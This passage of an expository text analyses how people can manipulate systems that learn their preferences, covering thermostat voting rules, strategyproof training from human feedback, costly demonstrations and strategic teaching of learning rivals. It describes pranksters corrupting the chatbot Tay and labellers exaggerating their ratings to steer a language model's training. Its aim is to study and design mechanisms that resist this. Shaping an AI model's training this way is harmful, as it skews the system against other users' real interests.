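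Fickinger and colleagues connect this exaggeration with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from the people who talked to it. Within a day, pranksters had trained it to make racist comments. They sent extreme messages, much as the gardener overstates her interest in vegetables, and they also sent a great many of them. Counting each person once would prevent people from gaining influence by sending more messages, but they would still have an incentive to be extreme.

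### Averages, medians and a shared thermostat

When one person exaggerates, it encourages the others to exaggerate too. Suppose three people share a room and prefer temperatures of 18, 20 and 25°C. The assistant sets the room to the average of the temperatures they request, so if everyone requests what they prefer, the room will be 21°C.

By the formula for feature matching, the person who wants 25°C should choose 75 − 38 = 37. If the thermostat accepts only settings from 10 to 30, she chooses 30 and the room warms to 22.7°C. The person who wants 18°C now needs 54 − 50 = 4, so he chooses 10 and the room cools to 20°C, which is what the third person wanted. The settings of 10, 20 and 30 are an equilibrium because nobody can gain by changing their own.

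It isn't clear that the household is worse off. The three people's distances from their favourite temperatures add up to 8 degrees with honest settings and 7 in the equilibrium. If discomfort grows with the square of the distance, total discomfort is lower with honest settings, at 26 against 29. But the assistant has certainly learned less, because a setting of 10 or 30 reveals little more than whether a person wanted the room cooler or warmer. If the person who wants 18°C moves out and the assistant averages the other two's stored settings, it will heat the room to 25°C, when their honest settings would have given 22.5°C.

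Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, showed that averaging has exactly one equilibrium outcome whenever preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person has a favourite value and, of two values on the same side of it, prefers the nearer one. Everyone whose favourite is above the outcome votes for the maximum, and everyone whose favourite is below it votes for the minimum. Only people whose favourite is the outcome itself may vote for something in between.

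When every vote has the same weight, the outcome under averaging is the median of the n favourites and the n − 1 fixed numbers that divide the permitted range into n equal parts. For the thermostat, the fixed numbers are 16.7 and 23.3. The median of 16.7, 18, 20, 23.3 and 25 is 20, which is also the middle person's favourite. But if the thermostat accepted settings from 15 to 35, the fixed numbers would be 21.7 and 28.3, and the room would settle at 21.7°C with the same three favourites. Whoever sets the permitted range can therefore influence the temperature.

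An assistant that used the median of the settings would reach 20°C without exaggeration. The person who wants 25°C can't raise the median by choosing a higher setting, because hers is already the highest, and choosing one below 20°C would only make the room colder. The same reasoning applies in reverse to the person who wants 18°C. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy for everyone, and economists call a rule with this property strategyproof.

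*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes a strategyproof rule as one that in effect offers each person a menu set only by the others' reports and gives her the option she likes best. When the others choose 18 and 20°C, the median rule offers the third person any temperature from 18 to 20°C, and an honest report gets her 20°C, the one she likes best. Averaging offers her anything from 16 to 22.7°C, but an honest report gets her only 21°C, so she has a reason to lie.

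*On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (Moulin, 1980) showed that the impossibility result does not apply when preferences are single-peaked, and that medians are central to the rules that become possible. A designer can add fixed votes, called phantom votes, before taking the median. For example, two phantom votes at 19°C would keep this room at 19°C to save energy, and nobody could gain by misreporting. The fixed numbers in Renault and Trannoy's formula work the same way. An assistant that took the median of those numbers and people's honest settings would always reach the temperature that averaging produces when people exaggerate.

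The median removes the incentive to exaggerate only if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person likes the outcome less as it moves further from her favourite in either direction. Suppose the third person likes 25°C best, but her second choice is 18°C, when she can sleep under a heavy duvet, and she likes 20°C least. If the others choose 18 and 20, an honest choice of 25 gives her 20°C. By choosing 18 instead, she gets 18°C, which she prefers. With single-peaked preferences, she would have no reason to do this, because a false choice can only leave the median where it is or move it further from her favourite.

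*New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) describes strategyproof rules that also cover several quantities, provided that a person's preferences about each one don't depend on the others. Problems arise when the quantities constrain each other, as they do under a shared budget. *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021) gives an example with three people and three projects, where each person wants to split the money equally between a different pair. The median for every project is half the budget, so the medians add up to one and a half times the budget.

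Scaling the medians to fit the budget lets voters manipulate the rule again. In another of their examples, a voter who wants to divide 100 units as 20, 20 and 60 gets 12.5, 12.5 and 75 if all five voters are honest. If she asks for 35, 35 and 30 instead, she gets the division she wants.

Puppe and Rollmann tested averaging and the scaled median in a laboratory, with groups of five dividing a budget among three projects. Under averaging, people mostly voted for extremes when the best strategy was easy to see. They voted honestly more often under the scaled median, though less often than theory suggests. No participant managed to exploit the scaling in the cases where it was possible. The scaled median also produced higher average welfare. So a rule that can be manipulated in theory may still work well if the manipulation is hard to find, although someone using a computer program to search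 for it would be harder to stop.

### Learning from strategic raters

Developers who train language models on human feedback also combine the preferences of many people. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters, called labellers, who want the finished system to suit them. Each of k labellers compares n pairs of responses. A labeller's payoff from a response is a weighted sum of its features, where each weight reflects how much she cares about that feature. An honest labeller chooses noisily according to her true weights, while a strategic one chooses as though she had different weights.

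Suppose the features are accuracy and warmth. Response A scores ½ on both, and response B scores ¾ on accuracy and 0 on warmth. One labeller cares only about accuracy and the other only about warmth. If both are honest, the total payoff is 1 from A and ¾ from B, so the system learns to give A. If the first labeller pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes accuracy, A's apparent total falls to ½ while B's stays at ¾, so the system switches to B. Her payoff rises from ½ to ¾, and the other labeller's falls from ½ to 0. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a method designed to protect the worst-off labeller can be manipulated in the same way.

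A single labeller can do almost unlimited damage in the worst case. Imagine ten labellers who each give accuracy a weight of 1 and an eleventh who cares only about humour. Response A is very accurate. Response B has a trace of humour and a great deal of rhyme, which nobody cares about. The eleventh labeller pretends to give rhyme a weight of 10, equal to the others' combined weight on accuracy. If B has slightly more rhyme than A has accuracy, the system learns to give B. The eleventh labeller gains a trace of humour, and the group loses nearly all its welfare. More data would not help, since the proof assumes that the system learns the reported weights perfectly. The attack does depend on the system accepting a report ten times as strong as anyone else's. Limiting every labeller to the same total weight would prevent it, but the example with accuracy and warmth shows that smaller distortions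 can also benefit a labeller.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof method, meaning one that removes the incentive to exaggerate, can lose much of the achievable welfare in the worst case. They measure a method by its approximation ratio, the welfare it achieves divided by the highest welfare possible. With k labellers, no strategyproof method can guarantee a ratio above 1/k, so with ten labellers such a method may achieve only a tenth of the possible welfare.

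The proof turns an election into a feedback problem. Each candidate becomes a response with its own feature, so labellers can rank the responses in any order. Each labeller values her favourite response at 1, her second choice at almost 1 and everything else at almost nothing. By Gibbard's theorem, a strategyproof method has to rely on dictators, meaning single labellers who decide the outcome, and on rules that choose between two responses fixed in advance. If k labellers each have a different favourite but share the same second choice, that second choice is worth almost k in total, while any one labeller's favourite is worth only about 1. A dictator always picks her own favourite. Fixed pairs don't help either, because when there are enough responses, at least one possible second choice will almost never be in the pair.

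This weakness also appeared in the example with two people and three actions. Strategyproof rules are poor at selecting compromises that are nobody's favourite. The bound describes the worst case, and groups whose members mostly agree would lose much less.

To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem and use a median. Their method estimates each labeller's weights from her comparisons, with a margin of error, and takes the median weight for each feature across labellers. It then chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable medians within those margins, so they call the method pessimistic.

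The main restriction is that the system must be able to raise or lower each feature, on average, without affecting the others. The best policy then pushes each feature to its maximum if the median weight is positive and to its minimum if the median is negative, so the labellers in effect hold a majority vote on each feature. A labeller who likes warmth can't change a negative median by claiming to like it more. When the reported weights are known exactly, honesty is a dominant strategy.

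With real data, estimation errors can occasionally flip the sign of a median, which gives labellers a small reason to misreport. Ignoring logarithmic terms, a labeller can gain at most an amount proportional to κ√(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons, so quadrupling the comparisons halves the bound. The factor κ is large if her comparisons provide little information about some of the policies the system might adopt.

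Responses A and B violate this restriction because the system can gain accuracy only by giving up warmth, and trade-offs like this are common in writing. The median can also be a poor guide to the total. Kleine Buening and colleagues bound the lost welfare by a term that shrinks as the number of labellers grows, but this works only if the median weight approaches the average. Suppose nine people in ten slightly dislike a feature, with a weight of −0.1, and the tenth needs it badly, with a weight of 5. The average weight is 0.41, so including the feature would maximise welfare, but the median is −0.1 however many people the developer asks.

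Wojtowicz and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about ordinary feedback training by considering a model that samples its responses instead of always giving the highest-scoring one. They assume that payoffs are linear in the features and that the training questions resemble those the model will later face. Under these assumptions, pooling everyone's comparisons has the same average effect on each person as a lottery in which the system answers each question by drawing a labeller at random and following her choice.

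Under this lottery, a labeller's influence on a question is proportional to how often she picks a response. Someone who slightly prefers A might honestly pick it 60% of the time, but she does better by picking it every time, just as the thermostat users do better by choosing 10 or 30. Once everybody does this, nobody can exaggerate further. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that pooled training becomes strategyproof in the limit where labels contain no noise. If every labeller also has the same share of the labels on every question, pooled training amounts to random dictatorship.

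Random dictatorship again loses welfare, and in the worst case the loss has no limit. A small group may care intensely about something that the majority mildly opposes, and the lottery will usually follow the majority. Wojtowicz and colleagues computed its effects on recorded human choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and the responses of language models. It lost only a limited fraction of the best possible welfare in all four. In the kidney and food data, people disagreed mostly about how much things mattered and seldom about which direction was better. The data on language models came from 2,387 people, some of whom would have been better off if the model had chosen its responses at random.

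## When demonstrations cost something

Gibbard's theorem leaves little room for honest rules because it treats a demonstration as a ballot, which people can cast without losing anything. In practice, people often do lose something by giving a misleading demonstration. A housemate who prefers pasta but cooks curry all week to influence the assistant also has to eat curry all week. Fickinger and colleagues propose using this loss to discourage deception. In what they call a collegial mechanism, people earn so much of their payoff through their own actions that they would lose more than they gained by misleading the assistant.

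Each principal i now chooses the demonstration τᵢ that maximises

βRᵢ(τᵢ) + E[Rᵢ(g(τᵢ, τ₋ᵢ))].

The first term is what she earns from the demonstration itself, and the second is her expected payoff from what the assistant does afterwards. β is the weight of the first term relative to the second, and is unrelated to the β in the noisy-choice model. The two terms count equally at β = 1, while at β = 0 only the second counts, so the demonstration again works like a ballot. In the earlier paper by Fickinger and colleagues, where α is the weight of the learning phase, β corresponds to α/(1 − α). β rises with the number of demonstrations a person gives and falls with the number of times the assistant acts on them.

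The loss from a misleading demonstration has to come from the person's own preferences. Fickinger and colleagues suggest that the chatbot Tay would have stayed out of trouble if it had learned from people's work accounts, where abusive posts have consequences. But people with unpopular tastes would also hide them on a work account. In the formula, a person loses only by departing from what she really likes. If she can also lose by showing what she likes, the assistant may learn what her colleagues approve of instead.

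### How large the cost must be

Suppose every payoff is a whole number from 0 to M. Fickinger and colleagues state that if β is greater than M, every mechanism is straightforward, whatever rule the assistant uses. They give no proof, but there is a short one for the case where the demonstration and the assistant's response are single actions. A person who demonstrates an action other than her favourite loses at least 1 on the demonstration, which is a loss of at least β after weighting. The assistant's action is worth between 0 and M to her, so she can gain at most M from changing it, which is less than β.

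When payoffs can be any real number, a misleading demonstration may lower a person's payoff by much less than 1. Let γ be the smallest gap in value between any group member's favourite action and her next best. The same argument then requires β to exceed M/γ. If payoffs go up to 10 and one housemate values pasta at 10 and curry at 9.9, β has to exceed 100, even if everyone else has much stronger preferences.

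The proof does not carry over to demonstrations with many steps. M limits the payoff from one step, but an assistant that acts for T steps can produce up to TM. A misleading demonstration may differ from the honest one in a single step and reduce the demonstrator's payoff by only β. With M = 1, T = 10 and β = 2, the stated condition holds, yet a demonstrator who loses 2 by misleading the assistant could gain as much as 10. For whole-number payoffs, β has to exceed TM, provided that chance plays no part in the demonstration. For real-valued payoffs, γ also has to be the gap between whole trajectories, because someone who can't reach her favourite action from her current state may be choosing between two others with nearly equal payoffs.

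Ties cause a different problem. Suppose Ana liked pasta and curry equally. Her best dish would still depend on what her housemates cooked, and neither choice would make her demonstrate a dish she liked less. No value of β would therefore give her a single best demonstration, so the mechanism would not be straightforward. The harm is limited, though, because either dish truthfully shows one of her favourites.

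Fickinger and colleagues also tested the idea on a simulated grid with two people, one who always demonstrated honestly and one who chose her demonstrations strategically. When β was above 100, the strategic person became honest too, and total welfare rose significantly. The program that chose her demonstrations weighed β times her reward against a squared distance in features, the same stand-in for payoff as before. The threshold of 100 is therefore specific to this set-up and is not evidence for or against the bounds above.

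### Three voters and three dishes

The bounds rule out every temptation under every rule, but a much smaller β can remove most of the temptation under a particular rule. Fickinger and colleagues calculate how much it removes in Ana's situation, a plurality vote with three voters, three options and ties settled at random.

Suppose a voter's payoffs from the three dishes are u₁ ≥ u₂ ≥ u₃ and add up to 1. If the other two voters agree on a dish, her vote changes nothing. If one of them votes for her favourite, she should too, because it then wins. Her choice is difficult only when the other two split between her second and third choices. Voting for her favourite then produces a three-way tie, worth (u₁ + u₂ + u₃)/3 = 1/3 on average. Voting for her second choice makes it win, which is worth u₂. If voting costs nothing, she does better by voting for her second choice whenever u₂ is greater than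 1/3.

To find what share of preferences this affects, we can plot each possible set of payoffs as a point. The points fill a triangle with corners at (1, 0, 0), (½, ½, 0) and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). The line u₂ = ⅓ runs from the last corner to the opposite side, where u₃ = 0 and u₂ ranges from 0 to ½. The tempted voters on that side have u₂ between ⅓ and ½, which is a third of its length. Because the line starts at the opposite corner, it cuts off the same fraction of the triangle's area, so one third of all preferences are manipulable.

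At β = 1, she also has to eat the dish she votes for. Honesty is now worth u₁ + 1/3 and desertion is worth 2u₂. A voter with payoffs of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 would gain 0.4 − 0.333 = 0.067 from the outcome by deserting but lose 0.1 on her own dinner, so she stays honest. The manipulable share falls to 1/9. The earlier of the two papers gives 1/9 as the share of preferences that are manipulable when people announce a favourite but not when they demonstrate it. The correct figure is 1/3 − 1/9 = 2/9, and 1/9 is the share that is still manipulable when they demonstrate it.

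These are shares of possible preferences, and real preferences may cluster anywhere in the triangle. A tempted voter also needs to know that the others are split. If she thinks each of them is equally likely to vote for any dish, she does best by voting for her favourite even when β is zero, because her vote raises any dish's chance of winning by the same amount.

People may also dislike deceiving others, which would give them another reason not to mislead an assistant. *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants could gain by coordinating on an outcome that the designer did not intend. They told the truth much more often when the wording made the deceptive action an explicit lie. The wording had a larger effect than changing the rules to make truth-telling a weakly dominant strategy. An aversion to lying may be of little help to an assistant that only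 watches, since someone who cooks curry has not said anything about what she likes.

### When the assistant uses the result again and again

The figure of 1/9 assumes that the assistant acts once. Suppose instead that it learns from one dinner and then cooks the winning dish K times. If ties are settled by a draw each time, a voter who faces the split expects

- βu₁ + K/3 from voting honestly, and
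- βu₂ + Ku₂ from voting for her second choice.

She deserts her favourite when K(u₂ − 1/3) is greater than β(u₁ − u₂). The boundary between honest and tempted voters is still a straight line from the corner (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), where both sides of the inequality are zero. On the opposite side of the triangle u₁ = 1 − u₂, and solving for u₂ puts the boundary at

u₂ = (β + K/3)/(K + 2β).

The manipulable share is the fraction of that side between this point and ½:

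1 − 2(β + K/3)/(K + 2β) = K/(3(K + 2β)).

With K = 1, this gives 1/3 at β = 0 and 1/9 at β = 1, as before. If β stays at 1 while the assistant keeps cooking, the share rises to 1/6 after two dinners, 28% after ten and 33% after a hundred. The protection disappears because misleading the assistant hurts the voter once but benefits her every time it acts. The voter with payoffs of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, who was honest when the result counted for one dinner, would vote for her second choice if it counted for two.

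The share depends only on the ratio of β to K. Keeping it at 1/9 requires β = K, and reducing it to 1% requires a β of about 16K. Impatience also lowers the share a little. If a person values each dinner at 90% of the one before, even an endless series is worth only ten dinners to her, so at β = 1 the share never rises above 28%.

### Handing over the controls

One way to make people lose more by misleading the assistant is to have them demonstrate more often. Fickinger and colleagues study this in their earlier paper, using a bandit apprentice game. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, which are the standard example of learning by repeated choice. An example of the game is a household that shares one speaker and can listen to several radio stations. In each round, the assistant either chooses a station or lets one person choose. Everyone hears the station and receives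 their own payoff from it. The assistant sees which station a person picks but not how much anyone enjoys it.

The N people first take T turns each, and the assistant then chooses once. Let R\* be a person's payoff from her favourite station and Δ the smallest amount she loses by picking another. Fickinger and colleagues state that if

T > R\*/((1 − γ)Δ),

she always does better by being honest throughout than by picking her favourite in less than a fraction γ of her turns. (This γ is a frequency, and not the gap of the same name above.) The reasoning is the same as in the one-step proof. Picking other stations in more than a fraction 1 − γ of her turns costs her more than (1 − γ)TΔ, while the assistant's single choice can bring her at most R\*. With R\* = 0.5 and Δ = 0.1, for instance, more than 50 turns are enough to ensure that misleading picks in over a tenth of them don't pay.

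This applies to a version of plurality voting. The assistant counts the station each person picked most often as that person's vote, then plays the winner. To change their recorded vote, a person has to pick other stations at least half the time, so γ can be ½. If each person's favourite is worth less than C to them and beats their next best station by more than ε, honest voting is a dominant strategy when T > 2C/ε. No one is a dictator, and any number of stations can be possible winners. For any fixed T, the guarantee excludes some people whose top two stations are worth nearly the same to them, but it excludes fewer as T grows.

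The guarantee covers only what a person can gain from the assistant, but other people's turns also affect her. If her housemates play the station she hates whenever she picks jazz, she may be better off giving up jazz, even if it is her favourite. The bound therefore holds only if other people's picks don't respond to hers, which is a strong assumption when everybody can hear each other's picks.

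Each person also needs more turns when the assistant acts many times. If it plays the winning station for K rounds, the possible gain is K times as large, so each person needs more than 2KC/ε turns. Learning then takes up the same large share of the household's time however long the assistant is used.

Two of three housemates value jazz at 0.5, news at 0.4 and rock at 0.1, while the third values rock at 0.5, jazz at 0.4 and news at 0.1. Jazz is therefore worth 1.4 in total and rock 0.7. Under the formula, each housemate needs about 10 turns for every round of use, or 30 rounds of learning in total. Whenever the third housemate has the remote, she honestly plays rock and the household loses 0.7. Over the whole period, it loses about 16% of the welfare that constant jazz would have produced. If the housemates were honest without an incentive, one turn each would have been enough, and the household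 would have lost 0.7 only once.

The formula can require more learning than necessary, because it allows for the largest gain that any preferences could produce. With payoffs of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, misleading the assistant gains a person at most 0.067 per round of use and lowers her payoff by 0.1 in at least half her turns. About 1.33K turns each would therefore be enough to deter her. That is still four rounds of learning for every round of use, and the household loses 13%. A designer can choose a shorter learning phase, but it has to grow in proportion to K or people will again have a reason to mislead the assistant.

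### Learning more than favourites

All this effort only gets people to show their favourites honestly, and with the earlier payoffs of (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6), their favourites never reveal the compromise. Each round in which the assistant follows one person's favourite gives the pair 0.2 less in total than the compromise would, and the assistant learns nothing new from seeing the same behaviour again. Fickinger and colleagues show that the total loss can therefore grow in proportion to the number of rounds. With a single person who chooses perfectly, there would be no loss, because the assistant would learn what to do from her first pick.

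An assistant does better if it learns how people rank all the actions. Researchers measure the welfare it can still lose by the distortion of its rule for choosing an action, which is the highest possible welfare divided by the welfare the rule achieves on average, in the worst case. They usually assume that each person's payoffs add up to 1. In *Distortion in Voting with Top-t Preferences*, Borodin, Halpern and colleagues note that when people reveal only their favourites, the best achievable distortion grows in proportion to M, where M now stands for the number of actions. This is no better in order of magnitude than choosing an action at random. They prove that if people rank their top √M actions, such as ten out of 100, a rule can reduce the distortion to the order of √M, and that longer rankings barely help.

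Fickinger and colleagues designed an algorithm that infers people's full rankings of actions from their behaviour. Everyone picks an action in each of up to M rounds. A person who picks an action she has not picked before receives her payoff from it and, in round t, gives it 1/t points. If she repeats an earlier pick, she receives no payoff and the action gets no points. Someone who picks actions in order of preference therefore gives her favourite 1 point, her second choice ½ and her third ⅓.

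After each round, the assistant may stop and choose an action at random, with probability 1 − 1/2^(1/M). It gets through all M rounds exactly half the time, and then draws an action with probability proportional to its points. (The earlier paper prints the chance of stopping as 1/2^(1/M). With three actions, that would end 99% of runs before the points were used.)

A person has two reasons to pick actions in her true order of preference. First, Fickinger and colleagues assume that people value a payoff less the later it arrives, so she wants her best actions first. Second, the points add up to the same total in any order, so she does best to give the most to the action she likes most, whatever the others do. *Optimal social choice functions* (Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues, 2015) introduced this scoring, known as the harmonic rule, for ordinary ballots. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional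 Fairness in Voting* (Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues, 2022) points out that the rule is strategyproof even then, since it amounts to a lottery over unilateral rules, which Gibbard's theorem allows. So the algorithm would have encouraged an honest ranking even if demonstrations had cost nothing.

People can still exploit the algorithm by withholding points. Suppose the person with payoffs of (0.6, 0.4, 0) faces an honest partner with the opposite ranking. If she also ranks honestly, the three actions earn 4/3, 1 and 4/3 points, and the draw is worth 0.327 to her. If she repeats her favourite in the third round, the last action earns only 1 point and the draw is worth 0.36. She gives up nothing, because the action she skipped was worthless to her. The assistant could prevent this by dividing any unused points equally among the actions a person never picked.

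With honest rankings, the distortion is at most on the order of √(M log M). Borodin and colleagues give a short proof for the harmonic rule. Let H = 1 + ½ + … + 1/M, which grows like log M, and let n be the number of people. Consider the action with the highest welfare:

- If it has at least n√(H/M) points, out of nH in total, the assistant chooses it with probability at least 1/(2√(MH)). The distortion is then at most 2√(MH).
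- If it has fewer points, its welfare is also below n√(H/M), because someone who ranks an action in place r can value it at no more than 1/r. A random choice has an average welfare of n/M, and the assistant makes one half the time. The distortion is again at most 2√(MH).

The second case explains the random stops, which would otherwise look wasteful. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues report that no strategyproof rule can improve on this rate of growth, while rules that people can manipulate achieve √M. Requiring strategyproofness therefore worsens the result by a factor of about √(log M), which is small even for long lists of actions.

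The guarantee is weak with 100 actions, where 2√(MH) is about 46 and the assistant might achieve only a forty-sixth of the possible welfare. It is stronger when there are fewer actions. In *Computational Aspects of Distortion*, Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues (2026) computed worst cases for up to five options, but their harmonic rule leaves out the random choice that the assistant makes half the time.

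| Rule | 3 options | 4 options | 5 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 2.16 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| Harmonic rule | 1.99 | 2.35 | 2.68 |
| Best deterministic scoring rule found | 5.50 | 8.33 | 11.42 |
| No randomised rule can go below | 1.84 | 2.09 | 2.30 |

Using full rankings instead of asking a randomly chosen person for her favourite reduces the worst-case distortion only slightly with three options, but by a third with five. Rules that don't use randomness do far worse throughout.

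Rankings barely help the two people whose compromise the assistant kept missing. If both rank honestly, the algorithm gives them an average total payoff of 0.66, compared with 0.60 from random dictatorship, 0.67 from choosing an action at random and 0.80 from the compromise (the middle action). The algorithm can't safely favour the compromise, because two people with payoffs of (0.98, 0.02, 0) and (0, 0.02, 0.98) would submit the same rankings, and the compromise would give them a total of only 0.04.

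## Leading a learner over many rounds

In the mechanisms described so far, the assistant mostly learns first and acts afterwards. Many systems do both at once for months or years, which gives people time to make up for an early sacrifice. Strategic teaching means giving up payoff now so that a learning opponent or assistant later acts more in the teacher's favor. A strategic teacher's interests may conflict with the learner's, unlike those of the principal who taught her assistant about paperclips and staples.

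A learner adjusts to what it has seen the principal do. If she always behaves the same way, it will usually settle on its best response to that behaviour. She can therefore choose the fixed behaviour that suits her best once the learner has adjusted, which makes her the Stackelberg leader. She has to be patient and adjust less than the learner does, but she doesn't have to announce a commitment or move first.

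### Teaching a rival to produce less

The classic example is a duopoly, a market with two firms. In each round, both firms choose how much to produce. The price is 120 minus their total output, but never falls below zero, and production costs nothing. A firm whose rival produces q earns the most by producing (120 − q)/2. If both produce 40, neither can earn more by changing its own output, so this is an equilibrium. The price is then 40, and each firm earns 1,600 a round.

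Now suppose one firm is a learner that responds best to whatever its rival produced in the previous round. The other firm, the teacher, produces 60 every time. In the first round the learner still produces 40, so the price falls to 20 and the teacher earns 1,200. From the second round on, the learner produces 30, the price is 30 and the teacher earns 1,800. Compared with the 1,600 a round it earned before, the teacher loses 400 in the first round and gains 200 in each later one, so it breaks even after three rounds. The learner's profit settles at 900, down from 1,600. In the long run, a fixed output of x earns the teacher x(120 − x)/2 a round, which is highest when x is 60.

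Teaching takes longer if the learner has a longer memory. Under a rule called fictitious play, the learner responds to the teacher's average output so far. If both firms have already produced 40 for ten rounds, the teacher earns less than 1,600 in each of the first 20 rounds of teaching and needs 60 rounds to break even.

A teacher can sometimes do better by mixing actions. Vundurthy, Kanellopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent Players in a Fictitious Play Framework*, give an example in which the teacher earns 6 a round in equilibrium and 7 by always playing an action called D. The learner's best response to D earns the learner 9. Another response would earn the learner 8 and the teacher 15. If the teacher plays a different action in one round out of six, the learner switches to the other response and the teacher averages 14.17 a round.

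In the duopoly, a learner that looks back only one round is especially easy to exploit. Suppose the teacher repeatedly produces 120, 72 and then 48 units. The 120 units drive the price to zero, so the teacher earns nothing, but the learner responds by producing nothing in the next round. The teacher then has the market to itself and sells 72 units at a price of 48, earning 3,456. The learner responds to the 72 units by producing 24, and the teacher sells 48 units at a price of 48, earning 2,304. Over the cycle the teacher averages 1,920 a round, more than any fixed output would earn. Schipper (2015), in *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games*, mentions an experiment in which a participant found a similar cycle.

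### Pretending to have other payoffs

The learner in the duopoly never considers what the teacher wants. Economists call such a learning rule uncoupled. It may use the learner's own payoffs and everything both players have done, but not the opponent's payoffs. Schipper proves a general theorem about these rules under four assumptions:

- There are two players with finitely many actions, and the game has at least one pure equilibrium, meaning one in which nobody randomises.
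- Each player sees what the other does.
- The learner's rule is uncoupled and belongs to a pair of rules that always leads to a pure equilibrium when both players follow them.
- Players care only about their average payoff in the long run.

A strategic teacher can then secure at least the Stackelberg leader's payoff in almost every such game. Averaged over all the games, she earns strictly more this way than by following her half of the pair.

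In the proof, the teacher acts as if she had different payoffs. In almost any game, changing only the teacher's payoffs can make the leader's action dominant and the outcome of leading the only equilibrium. The learner's rule must reach that equilibrium in the changed game. Since the rule doesn't depend on the teacher's payoffs, the learner responds the same way in the original game if the teacher behaves as she would in the changed one. In the duopoly, for example, a firm with a subsidy of 30 a unit would produce 60 in equilibrium and its rival would produce 30. A teacher without the subsidy can get the same outcome by imitating that firm. In Schipper's own example, a simplified duopoly with different numbers, pretending earns the teacher 15 a round instead of 13.

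Teaching does not benefit the teacher in every game. Schipper identifies two classes of games in which suitable uncoupled rules leave neither player with a reason to deviate. In the first, each player can find the equilibrium by ruling out only their own dominated actions. The second is games of common interest, in which one outcome is best for both players. The theorem also does not account for what the teacher loses while teaching, because losses in any finite number of early rounds do not affect a long-run average.

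### When the assistant does estimate payoffs

An assistant that infers preferences is not uncoupled, because its job is to estimate other people's payoffs. A principal may still have a reason to misrepresent their preferences, for instance if the assistant also serves other people or works for somebody else.

A teacher can still lead a learner that estimates the teacher's payoffs, because the estimates come from behaviour that the teacher controls. Schipper argues that teaching remains possible against learners who use some information about their opponents' payoffs, including Bayesian learners, but that the opportunities then depend on the learner's initial beliefs. A Bayesian rival in the duopoly would conclude that the teacher had a subsidy only if the rival had already thought a subsidy possible. A patient Bayesian learner may also refuse to accept the follower's role.

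Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, study a learner that is formally the leader. It first learns the follower's payoffs from his behaviour and then commits to its best strategy against him. In their example, a ranger can patrol one of two conservation areas and a poacher attacks one of them. The ranger gains about 1 if she catches him and loses 1 if she doesn't. He loses 1 if caught. There are two types of poacher:

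- A type A poacher gains 3 from an unguarded area 1 and 1/3 from an unguarded area 2.
- A type B poacher gains 1 from either.

The ranger does best against a known type A poacher by patrolling area 1 three quarters of the time. The poacher then expects to gain nothing in either area, and she earns about ½. Against a known type B, she splits her time evenly and earns about zero. A type A poacher can therefore gain by behaving like type B. The ranger then splits her time evenly, so he attacks area 1 for an expected payoff of ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1, and her payoff drops to zero.

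The ranger can prevent this with almost no loss to her own payoff. When the poacher appears to be type B, she patrols area 1 very slightly more than half the time, so that a real type B would attack area 2. A poacher pretending to be type B would have to attack area 2 as well, where he expects to lose 1/3, so he does better by behaving honestly. If the two types are equally common, the ranger now averages about 0.25 instead of zero.

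Finding such a policy is much harder in general. Gan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can approximate the best one to any useful degree, unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false. The problem becomes tractable if the ranger may randomise over strategies and considers only policies under which every type does best by being honest.

The follower's deception can also help the learner. Suppose two players each get −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does. The learner would normally commit to defecting. If the follower behaves as though he prefers mutual cooperation, the learner can safely commit to cooperating, and both get −1 instead of −2.

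The follower has even more power if he can imitate any payoffs. Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) prove in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* that he can then bring about any outcome that gives the learner at least its maximin payoff, the most it can guarantee itself whatever he does. He can also efficiently compute which payoffs to imitate. In the duopoly the maximin payoff is zero, because a rival can always flood the market. If the firms choose from a finite list of outputs, a follower could therefore persuade a learning leader to produce almost nothing and take nearly all of the 3,600 that a monopolist would earn. He would do this by responding as though he would rather flood the market than share it.

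This is a worst case because the learner accepts every response as sincere, and the follower knows its payoffs and loses nothing during learning. A real firm might have to flood the market many times before its rival gave up.

### What no-regret learning protects against

Computer scientists often judge a learner by its regret, which is how much more it could have earned by playing the best single action throughout, given what its opponent did. A no-regret learner's average regret per round shrinks towards zero, whatever the opponent does. The duopoly learner that looks back one round is not a no-regret learner. Against the cycle of 120, 72 and 48, it averages 384 a round, but it would have averaged 600 by always producing 30.

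A teacher can still lead a no-regret learner. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) prove in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that, in a long enough game, she can get an average payoff as close as she likes to the Stackelberg payoff if none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated. She plays the Stackelberg leader's strategy in every round, adjusted slightly so that the response she wants is strictly best, so a learner that kept responding in any other way would accumulate regret.

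*Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) shows that against some no-regret learners, a teacher needs exponentially many rounds to approach the Stackelberg payoff. A teacher who faces several learners at once may never reach it. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the teacher earns strictly less than the Stackelberg payoff, because the learners need not settle into a Nash equilibrium with each other.

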